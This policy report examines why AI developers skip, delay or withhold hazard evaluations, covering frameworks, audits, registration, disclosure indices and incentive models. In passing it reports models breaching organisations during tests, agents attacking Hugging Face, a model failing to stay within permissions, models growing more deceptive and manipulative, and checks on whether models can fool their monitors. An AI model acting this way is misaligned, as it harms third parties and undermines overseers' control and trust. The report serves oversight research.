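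Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report anything likely to change the government's or the public's view of the risks, even if nobody was hurt. Examples include unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. Developers would then report more of what they notice, but they would not have to run tests.

### What developers promise in their own frameworks

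SB 53 holds developers to their own frameworks, so much of what it requires depends on what those frameworks contain. Twelve companies published frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Stelling and colleagues, of the research group SaferAI, scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the company's decisions. Each score runs from 0 to 100 per cent, with 0 for a framework that does not mention the practice. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

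Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. A framework that combined the best provision any company had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could promise much more by adopting provisions that others already have.

Three of the scores bear directly on non-testing and non-disclosure. They cover how far a company commits to sharing its evaluation results, whether it commits to testing on a regular schedule, and whether it explains how its testers will match a real attacker's effort to draw out dangerous abilities.

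| Company | Transparency of results (%) | Frequency of evaluation (%) | Effort to draw out abilities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 77 | 100 | 75 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 0 | 90 |
| Microsoft | 64 | 75 | 75 |
| Google DeepMind | 43 | 10 | 50 |
| NVIDIA | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Cohere | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| G42 | 21 | 50 | 50 |
| Meta | 21 | 0 | 50 |
| Amazon | 21 | 0 | 25 |
| xAI | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Magic | 0 | 50 | 0 |
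| Naver | 0 | 90 | 0 |

Promising to publish results is evidently separate from promising to test. OpenAI scores well for sharing results but zero for committing to a testing schedule. Naver, a South Korean internet company, commits to evaluating its models every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold, but scores zero for sharing the results.

All twelve companies also scored zero on whether their frameworks promise to let outside evaluators write up their findings independently and without suppression. Without such a public promise, an overseer that sees no outside report cannot tell whether no outsider tested the model or the company blocked the findings. The same uncertainty arises when a company reports no results from its own tests. The zero scores do not show that any company has suppressed a report, and a private contract could protect an evaluator even if the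 framework does not.

The frameworks also do not require companies to look for hazards they have not already listed. Nine of the twelve score zero for committing to search for unknown risks, and none scores above 10 per cent. Cohere openly excludes some hazards, including the risk that a model could copy itself, arguing that research into them is still immature. That may be a fair reading of the research, but a company that doesn't test for a hazard does nothing to improve the evidence about it.

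These scores measure companies' written frameworks, so a company that tests carefully would score badly if its framework were vague, and one with a detailed framework would score well even if it ignored it. The scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that SaferAI later assessed. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

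### How a promise can make a finding costly

Many frameworks tie a developer's obligations to its test results. If a test shows that a model has reached a certain level of danger, the developer has to add safeguards or stop work on the model. These obligations protect the public only if the developer runs the test, and they can discourage the developer from running it.

Suppose release is worth 1 to the developer and the model is hazardous with probability 0.3. Adequate safeguards cost 0.4, and releasing a hazardous model without them costs the developer 0.1 in lawsuits and lost customers. If the developer hasn't promised to act on a bad result, a free and conclusive test cannot hurt it, because it can ignore the result and accept the loss of 0.1. If it has made that promise, the same test leaves it worse off by 0.3 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.09 on average. Unless something requires the test, the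 developer does better to skip it, which doesn't break the promise.

Reversing the default, so that the developer must add safeguards unless a test shows that the model doesn't need them, gives the developer a reason to test. Skipping the test then costs it 0.4 for certain, while running the test costs it 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 on average, a saving of 0.28. A fixed testing schedule also helps, because the developer can't choose when to test. Microsoft, for instance, commits to re-evaluating its models at least every six months.

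Laws, like promises, can discourage companies from assessing risks. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, companies have a reason to skip it or do it less rigorously.

A strict commitment can also affect how a developer interprets the tests it runs. Stelling and colleagues cite Holden Karnofsky's argument, in a post about the third version of Anthropic's policy, that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. For example, if staff know that one answer will halt a major project, they may be slower to reach it when the evidence is ambiguous. That version dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally, and the company published extensive reasons for the change.

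Other companies have loosened their frameworks with less explanation. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards, but by August its framework said only that it "may" share unredacted documents with them. Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Stelling and colleagues accept that such changes may reflect learning, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do unless the company explains them.

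More flexible promises about how to respond to a bad test result make such a result less damaging to the developer, who is then less tempted to avoid finding one. But they also give an overseer less to enforce. A framework would handle this trade-off better by specifying the tests in detail and leaving more room for judgement about the response than by doing the opposite.

### Making developers produce the information

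A regulator could specify what developers must investigate instead of waiting for them to find something. Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum requirements for risk assessments, and reports at regular intervals instead of only around a release. They credit METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, with the point that regular reporting also removes the incentive to rush an assessment before a release.

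Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions for developers to answer about the models they use internally. Developers would say how they have stress-tested their safeguards, including whether they have explicitly checked if a model can consistently fool the systems that monitor it. They would also report the models' scores on tests of AI research ability after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

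Direct questions like these address one of the difficulties of interpreting silence, because a developer that has not run a test has to say so, and one that has run it cannot deny it without lying. The answers will lead to more testing only if the overseer treats "we have not checked" as a reason to act. In the running example with a threshold of 0.5, honestly giving that answer is enough for release.

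Developers object that such duties are expensive and would expose their secrets. Charnock and colleagues concede that the more complex tests need a lot of computing power and are hard to run reliably, and that details of internal models could reveal a company's research plans to competitors. They reply that leading developers already report these scores when they release a model. A company could publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators in confidence.

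In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) make a similar case about software that decides matters such as who gets a loan. They argue that companies can use claims of trade secrecy to hide choices that serve themselves at the public's expense, so regulators should not accept those claims without scrutiny. Where a secret is genuine, the law can require disclosure in stages, in part, or only to certain audiences.

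Confidential reporting addresses the worry about secrecy, but a prescribed test can also go out of date. Charnock and colleagues note that the tests they recommend may already be getting too easy to show differences between the most capable models. If a statute names a test, developers could go on passing it long after it has stopped revealing anything. Arnold and Llerena would therefore give an agency the power to revise the requirements, and the agency would then have to keep them current.

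### Letting outsiders examine the developer

An outside examiner can notice missing tests that a reader of the developer's published results usually cannot. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits by independent experts with access to a company's unreleased models, internal records and staff. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking only those the company had selected. They would also examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions.

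Such examinations can reveal problems that a company has missed. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents internally and found several new vulnerabilities.

Some rules already provide for outside examiners. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, and the EU Code calls for independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

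President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a signatory that ignores it faces no legal penalty. A signatory's auditor could expose a gap in testing only if the audit covered the tests the company had not run as well as those it had.

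Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, by how much confidence they justify. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and they recommend that all frontier developers start there. The second requires more access and less reliance on the company's word, and they want the most advanced developers to reach it soon. Only an audit at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Audits can therefore make it harder to hide a result, but they cannot yet guarantee that none has been hidden.

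Audits could also become a formality, particularly if companies pay their auditors and can pick a lenient one. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and other ways of paying for audits. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. These measures address the auditor's incentives, but they would take time to set up, and the field still has few qualified auditors.

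An examiner's findings help the public only if someone publishes them. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that grant deep access currently usually do so under individually negotiated contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes several possible arrangements for evaluators who work inside a company. Complete secrecy would make companies more willing to host evaluators, but would put no public pressure on them to fix what the evaluators found. In one intermediate arrangement, the developer could block publication of the findings but would still have to disclose the assessment's purpose and dates.

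Disclosing which developers hosted an assessment could make a large difference, because the public can then infer from a missing report that the findings were bad. Otherwise, a developer that blocks a bad report can pass for one that never hosted an assessment. With disclosure, the developer's remaining option is to refuse to host one, so the arrangement works best when the overseer expects every developer to take part.

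### Protecting those who report

Fear of legal consequences can discourage people from looking for hazards or reporting them. Brundage and colleagues propose "targeted safe harbours" to protect auditors and researchers who investigate in good faith and follow established practice. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law could let developers anonymise and combine their reports, so that the government learns about problems without punishing the companies that looked for them.

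If broad protection let a company escape responsibility for harm simply by reporting a hazard first, victims might go uncompensated and the company would have less reason to make its model safe. Brundage and colleagues say that safe harbours must avoid such a gap in liability. A safe harbour could do this by protecting investigation and reporting while leaving the company liable for any damage its model does.

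Even narrow legal protection for developers that report hazards promptly helps only when they avoid testing for fear of legal consequences. If the law penalises developers for hazards they know about, this protection removes a reason to stay ignorant. It does not help when a developer avoids a test because a bad result would prevent the model's release. Anonymous reports can inform new rules, but they cannot support decisions about individual models, such as whether to block a release, because the overseer cannot tell which model a report concerns.

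### Registering tests in advance

A developer that can design its test after seeing some results, or define failure afterwards, has a good chance of reporting success. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that developers register four things before deciding whether to release a model: the kinds of harm they will test for, how rare a failure the test should be able to detect, how they will choose their test cases, and what results would change the decision. The public record would then show whether a developer had changed its test or criteria to fit the results.

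Registration would also expose missing results, which are hard to spot under current reporting. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 AI models, from tests of all kinds, not just hazard tests. For 98.2 per cent of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold about half the time. Readers who see a single favourable score therefore seldom have another to check it against, and they have no list of the tests whose scores were not published.

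A public register could reveal dangerous information, since a detailed plan for testing whether AI helps people make weapons might help someone make one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests that government AI safety institutes could run a secure register with restricted access and have independent experts review each plan before the experiment begins. The public would be less able to check the results, but an overseer with access could still check them.

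The same proposal would prevent developers from running a small study, finding nothing and describing the model as safe. Under it, a study should be large enough to have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. A developer that found no significant effect would then have to show that any remaining effect was too small to matter.

A register of evaluations would not stop a developer from running none. As the earlier comparison of registries showed, it can even help a developer prove that it has not tested, which benefits the developer if the overseer permits release anyway. A register therefore needs to be paired with either a duty to test or an overseer that blocks the release of models without a registered evaluation.

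## Which hazard evaluations have AI developers skipped, delayed or withheld?

Developers publish some of their hazard evaluations in system cards (also called model cards), the documents that accompany a new model. Nobody keeps a public list of every evaluation developers have run, so outsiders looking for gaps have to compare one developer's documents with another's or ask the companies directly.

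| What outsiders find | What they can establish | What usually stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluation known | The developer has published none | Whether it ran one |
| Evaluation run but unpublished | A result exists, because the developer or a tester has said so | What the result was |
| Evaluation published late | When the result came out | When the developer first knew it |
| Evaluation published without enough detail | What the developer concluded | Whether the test supports that conclusion |

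Outsiders can't tell the first two cases apart unless someone reveals that a test took place. Occasionally a developer says which case applies. Z.ai, a Chinese company, said in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it had commissioned no outside safety testing before releasing its GLM-5 model. Developers don't explain most gaps this way, so "none reported" below means only that no result is public.

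### Counting what companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best-known measure of openness in general, scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), seven of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 got lower scores the second time. Meta fell by 29 points and Mistral by 37. Part of the overall drop comes from changes to the index, because the researchers revised the indicators, made several of them stricter and added new companies. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training,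 but in 2025 it did not.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. For six companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers had to gather the information themselves. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so scores partly reflect how much effort a company put into answering.

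The total score is a poor guide to hazard evaluations because most of the indicators concern other matters, such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published a wide range of evaluation results but often explained little about their methods, so outsiders frequently lacked the detail to repeat a test. Only some companies let outsiders examine a model before its release.

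Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) found that no company it assessed adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions in a test of refusals could look safer than it is. The index covers models that are now out of date, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5.

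*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scores the documentation of 50 AI models out of 100 points, using only public online documents. It gives more weight to safety, which accounts for 45 of the points. Three language models read each model's documents and voted on whether the documents covered a topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out.

Documentation was weakest for tests of deceptive behaviour. Each of the 50 models could score up to 4 points for it, and together they missed 148 of the 200 points available. They missed 124 of 200 for hallucinations (confident false statements) and 116 of 200 for child safety.

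xAI scored about 80 per cent on this measure, among the best results, although it had tied for last in the Stanford index. The two studies rewarded different kinds of disclosure, and one relied on language models to do the scoring. A ranking of companies by openness therefore depends heavily on what the researchers choose to count. Neither study can say how many tests a company ran and kept to itself.

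### Tests with and without safeguards

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters that block dangerous answers. Testing a model without these safeguards shows what it could help someone do if they got past the safeguards, for example by tricking the model, retraining it or stealing it. Testing it with the safeguards in place shows how well they work. Publishing the results of only one of these tests can be misleading.

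*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviews whether companies had published safety evaluations from before mitigation, after mitigation, or both. The table combines that review with the updated summary in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025). The models in the table are all old now, so it records practice in 2024 and early 2025.

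| Model | Results without safeguards | Results with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Not yet; OpenAI had promised a system card | Not yet |
| Anthropic Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes | No |
| Google Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Meta Llama 3.1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba Qwen-2.5 | No | Basic tests only |
| DeepSeek R1 | No | No |

Only one of the seven entries has both kinds of result, and some of the others are also hard to interpret. Anthropic tested what it called a "low-refusal" version of its models but did not say how often that version still refused. Meta publicly described its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks in a single sentence, saying it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious users could do. Meta did not say whether the model it tested had safeguards.

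Google published results for Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place. At the time, customers could retrain the model on data of their choosing, which made the safeguards easy to remove. Results without the safeguards would therefore have been relevant to a product Google was already selling.

Bowen and colleagues also ran a small experiment to show how much the missing half can matter. They had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they measured each model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry with questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

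| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

A reader who saw only the first column of results would think GPT-4o and o1 equally dangerous. With only the second column, they would treat o1 like the two models below it, although o1 had much more knowledge and would be more dangerous if someone bypassed its safeguards. The experiment illustrates the argument but does not measure the models' real risk, because answering chemistry questions is very different from making a weapon.

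Reporting has improved since then, at least among the largest American developers. Evidence the Future of Life Institute collected in 2026 shows that Anthropic, Meta and xAI all tested versions of their latest models with safeguards removed. OpenAI gave outside testers versions that refused less often. The evidence lists no such version in Google's own tests, although Google's outside testers worked without the usual filters.

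Meta has changed the most. It reported that its Muse Spark model reached the company's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards, and "moderate or lower" with them. Bowen and colleagues had asked for this kind of before-and-after comparison.

### The leading models of mid-2026

The AI Safety Index compares the main models of nine developers in the United States, China and Europe. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered public documents up to 3 June 2026, so the comparison leaves out later releases such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The institute also sent each company a survey, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied.

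A panel of seven experts then graded the companies. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D−, and the other four an F. The experts chose their own weights for the evidence, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how the panel reached a grade. The evidence sheets the panel used are more informative, and the table summarises what they record about each company's own hazard evaluations.

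| Model | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking | Automating AI research | Deception and misalignment | Manipulating people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Yes | Yes | None reported | Yes | Yes |
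| DeepSeek V4 | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | No details | Capability score only | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba) | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Mistral Large 3 | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

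The developers described a hazard evaluation in 22 of the 45 cells. Of the other 23, 20 belong to the three Chinese companies and France's Mistral. Among the American developers, whose gaps are narrower, OpenAI and Meta reported no separate evaluation of whether their models could manipulate people. Meta did test social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) as part of its work on hacking.

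Z.ai's two partial entries show that it can be hard to tell a missing test from an unpublished one. According to the sheets, Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final round of safety evaluations. This implies that Z.ai ran some safety evaluations, but the sheets give no details of them. Z.ai also published a score of 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, a test of whether AI can find weaknesses in real software. Anthropic used CyberGym as part of its risk assessment, whereas Z.ai presented it as a measure of ability and did not discuss what the result meant for safety.

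A Chinese company with a blank row may still have assessed its model. Chinese rules require security assessments before a public AI service launches, and outsiders may not have seen the results. But those assessments may not have covered the hazards in the table. According to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule in China yet addresses the most extreme risks or specifies how to assess them.

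Outsiders can partly fill these gaps by testing a model once it is public. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, measures how models respond to expert virology questions that they should refuse. Lower scores are better, and a score of 100 appears to mean that a model refused none. DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large 3 both scored 100, GPT-5.5 scored 84 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.5, even though Google had reported evaluations for all five hazards. A full row in the table therefore shows that a company looked for hazards, but not that its safeguards are strong. These outside tests also come too late to inform the decision to release a model.

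Alibaba's row is blank, but the panel's reviewers praised the company for being more open than its peers about its models' misaligned behaviour. They also said it had properly handled an incident in which one of its models acted without permission. So a company can disclose something about a hazard without publishing an evaluation of it.

### What the published evaluations leave out

A "yes" in the table can stand for very different tests. For manipulation, Google measured how much its model changed the beliefs of human participants in a study. Anthropic tested whether its model could run campaigns to suppress votes or deepen political divisions. xAI measured whether Grok would lie under pressure and whether it flattered users, which is related but does not show how well Grok could manipulate someone.

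Published conclusions are also hard to compare because each company judges its models against its own thresholds. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High", one level below its top category, while Google placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its first warning level. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether Opus 4.7 could meaningfully help someone make known weapons, and applied strong protections. It concluded that the model could not meaningfully help someone make new kinds of weapon. xAI published scores for Grok 4.1 without assigning it a risk level.

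Evaluations of whether a model could automate AI research are especially hard to check. OpenAI's evaluations included 41 real faults from its own experiments and 20 problems that had each delayed its staff by at least a day. These tests are probably closer to real research than most public ones, but outsiders cannot rerun them without OpenAI's internal code and records.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 was not close to replacing its researchers, relying partly on a senior official's judgement, which was based on interactions with employees and observation of the company's research. Anthropic also tested the model on specific research tasks but did not use the results to make this determination. Readers know how Anthropic reached its conclusion but have little means of checking it.

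When Google evaluated Gemini 3.1 Pro on a public set of seven research tasks, it skipped two that required internet access and said which ones, so readers can judge whether the omission matters. Google was less direct about some other details of the evaluations, for which the system card refers readers to a report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro.

None of the nine companies reported a human uplift trial for its model in the table. In such a trial, some participants attempt a dangerous task, or a safe substitute, with the model's help, and others attempt it without. The comparison shows how much the model adds to what people could already do, which a test of the model alone cannot show.

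The leading companies have run or supported uplift trials before. Anthropic ran two for Opus 4.6, the model before Opus 4.7, including one in which experts with doctorates worked out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. A laboratory trial, partly funded by an industry group, included Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised trial since the GPT-5 system card. Anthropic's evaluations of Opus 4.7 did not include an uplift trial, and nothing public shows whether OpenAI ran one for GPT-5.5 or Google ran one for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

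### Results that exist but remain private

Companies have said that some evaluation results are unpublished. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some findings from outside testers remain internal. It added that some testers themselves prefer this, including the British and American government institutes in some of their work.

OpenAI's outside testers can publish freely if they test a model that is already public. Results from before the release are confidential, and testers need OpenAI's approval to publish them. OpenAI agrees with testers on the excerpts that appear in its system cards but has the final say. Google also decides what its system cards include, and publishes its own summaries of outside testers' findings. Anthropic's testers may publish independently, but the company reviews the text first and may remove parts of it.

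Whatever the reason for these restrictions, a reader who sees a favourable excerpt cannot tell what else the tester's report contained. OpenAI and Google both say that payment never depends on the results.

Programmes that reward people for finding weaknesses can also produce private results. From April to June 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single method that would get GPT-5.5 to answer a set of five dangerous biology questions. Participants had to keep their prompts, the model's answers and their findings confidential. Google's programme lets researchers decide when to publish, though it expects advance notice and may withhold the reward if publication puts users in danger.

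The Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that any of the nine companies had commissioned an independent review of its internal evaluations of the model listed in the table, although several had let outsiders run separate tests.

### Evaluations and incidents disclosed late

A developer can publish all its evaluation results but do so too late to affect a decision, as with OpenAI's Deep Research in early 2025. When Bowen and colleagues reviewed the product, people were already using it and OpenAI had described its risk as "medium", but OpenAI had not yet published the system card that would explain why.

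More recently, OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of GPT-5.5 finished after the company had already been using the model widely for some time. Testing finished before the public release, so the results could inform the decision to release the model but not the earlier decision to let staff use it. Meta reported that its outside tests of Muse Spark finished before broad internal use. Anthropic and Google did not specify the order. The institute's summary describes OpenAI as the only company to reveal the order, but its evidence sheet includes Meta's answer.

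Incidents during testing can take months to become public. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. The evaluations dated back to April, at least three months before the disclosure.

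That interval could mean that Anthropic knew about the breaches for months and said nothing, or that it discovered them shortly before announcing them. The dates alone don't show which, and the same problem arises in judging late disclosures generally.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Until then, OpenAI had failed to notice what its agents were doing, which is different from withholding what it knew.

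### Bad results that developers made public

Developers also publish results that reflect badly on their models. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 was "slightly more misaligned" than earlier models, although it found no evidence of severe problems. xAI reported that Grok 4.1 had become more deceptive and more manipulative. Google disclosed that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the company's warning level for hacking, and Meta reported that Muse Spark was rated "high risk" when tested without safeguards.

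These disclosures show that the companies do not hide every unfavourable result. But all four released their models anyway, so the disclosures do not show how a company would treat a result that prevented a release.

GPT-6 Astra is a stronger example of a developer publishing a finding that limited what it could sell to most customers. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework, for cybersecurity. It confirmed the classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had given any model that rating in that category. The finding did not stop the release, which began two days later, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

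Internal tests apparently stopped the release of Astra's successor. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October but shelved the launch after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions during the tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Cases in which a developer cancels a release because of test results are probably harder to find than cases in which the model reaches the public. Developers usually publish their evaluations when they release a model, so the results that led to a cancellation may never appear in a system card. A record based on system cards will therefore miss some cases in which testing worked as intended, as well as some in which a developer hid a bad result.

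## Does strategic ignorance explain the gaps in AI developers' testing?

A developer will leave gaps in its testing if it gains by not knowing whether its model is dangerous, but also if it is short of time, has no good test or would break the law by running one. The economic models cover only the first case, and economists built them to describe sellers, drug companies and certifiers.

There seems to be no formal model of an AI developer deciding whether to run a hazard evaluation. The closest work on AI assumes that testing happens. In the licensing scheme of Singh and colleagues, developers choose whether to enter the market, and the regulator evaluates those that do. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI companies that divide their budgets between research, safety and products, but an evaluator scores every company in every round. *The Oracle's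 Gambit* (2026) compares ways of releasing a model, not decisions about testing it. Whether the older theory applies to AI therefore depends on how well its assumptions fit.

### Whether a developer can release an untested model

A developer is tempted to skip a test when the overseer will permit release without one, as in the running example at a threshold of 0.5. The United States comes close to allowing this. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can volunteer their most powerful models for government examination, which may last up to 30 days, before any other trusted partner gets access. Nothing in the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In the European Union, where the law requires an evaluation, the theory predicts that developers are more likely to run easy tests than to skip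 testing.

Congress is considering stricter rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block releases. A House bill introduced in November 2026 would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine a model for dangerous hacking and weapons abilities. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline.

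Even a compulsory review might leave a developer some reason not to test. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of being hazardous, and the agency finishes 80 per cent of its reviews in time and catches every hazardous model it reviews. A developer that skips its own test can release the model with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76. If it tests first, has to hand over the result and is always refused release after a bad one, the probability is 0.7.

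### Whether results are hard evidence and silence looks suspicious

The theory assumes that a developer can hide a result but cannot forge one. Real developers can do more than hide results. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares them to banks that game regulators' stress tests, and suggests that they may have considerable leeway to manipulate the information they share. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, cites reports that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned model to a public benchmark and released a different one. Genuine results can also mislead. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* describes how people use scores on GPQA, a respected test of science questions, to support inflated claims about AI reasoning.

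Suppose every developer runs a conclusive test, but some of those with hazardous models can make a bad result look good. This has the same effect on the overseer's belief as the lenient public test described earlier. With a threshold of 0.8, the overseer still permits release if at most 7/12 of the developers with hazardous models can do this. If more can, it refuses everyone, including those whose good results are genuine, so testing no longer helps anyone get release. Some tests may therefore be missing because a good result would not earn enough trust to justify the expense, rather than because developers fear a bad one.

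The theory also assumes that the overseer treats silence as a warning. In laboratory experiments, people did this too little, and some policymakers treat a lack of evidence as reassuring. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Several members of Congress had opposed it partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties, and the governor argued that AI policy must rest on empirical evidence. There may have been other good reasons to reject the bill, but an overseer that acts only on proof of harm gives the companies best placed to produce that proof a reason not to produce it.

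A trusting overseer does not by itself give developers a reason to avoid testing, because they can test in private and hide a bad result without arousing suspicion. The prediction is then that developers will test and hide bad results rather than skip testing, unless knowing the results could itself harm them, for example because a court might later order the company to hand over its records.

Cofone and Strandburg propose that when an automated system's errors fall very unevenly across social groups or types of outcome, regulators should presume that its operator owes further disclosure, unless the operator can rebut that presumption. A similar legal presumption about missing hazard evaluations would make a developer explain each gap. It would need a different trigger, though, because error rates are known only after someone has measured them.

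### What developers know before they test

In the running example, the developer starts with the same 0.7 as the overseer. Real developers know more than the overseer because they have tested earlier models and watched the new one during training, and their staff may already be using it. A sceptical overseer can then push them towards testing, as in the earlier example with two kinds of developer, but a less sceptical one lets them skip the tests they expect to fail.

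Private suspicions affect different developers in opposite ways. Suppose a developer must publish every result and a bad one prevents release, but the overseer permits the release of untested models. As before, release is worth 1 and a hazardous release costs the developer *D*. Let *h* be the developer's own estimate of the chance that its model is hazardous, *c* the cost of the test and *g* the gain in reputation from a good result. Testing is then better than not testing by

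*g* − *c* + *h*(*D* − 1 − *g*).

The table shows this value when *g* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.03.

| Developer's estimate that the model is hazardous | Value of testing if *D* is 0.5 | Value of testing if *D* is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 10% | −0.04 | 0.12 |
| 50% | −0.26 | 0.50 |

A developer that would bear little of the damage tests only where it is fairly sure of passing, while one that would bear most of it has more to gain from testing when it is more worried. Researchers could tell the two apart if they knew what developers suspected beforehand.

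### Releasing one model after another

The theoretical models mostly describe a single decision, but AI companies release new systems several times a year and need people to trust each one. Hiding a result is therefore riskier, because exposure could also hurt later releases. Suppose hiding a bad result gains the developer one release's worth of business, and there is a one-in-five chance that someone will expose it. Hiding the result is profitable on average unless exposure would lose the developer more than five releases' worth of future business.

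Repeated releases put less pressure on a developer that never tests than on one that hides results, because it has nothing to expose. Outsiders may still notice that hazards keep turning up in areas it did not examine. They may also notice when a company stops reporting a test it used to run, which looks worse than never having reported it.

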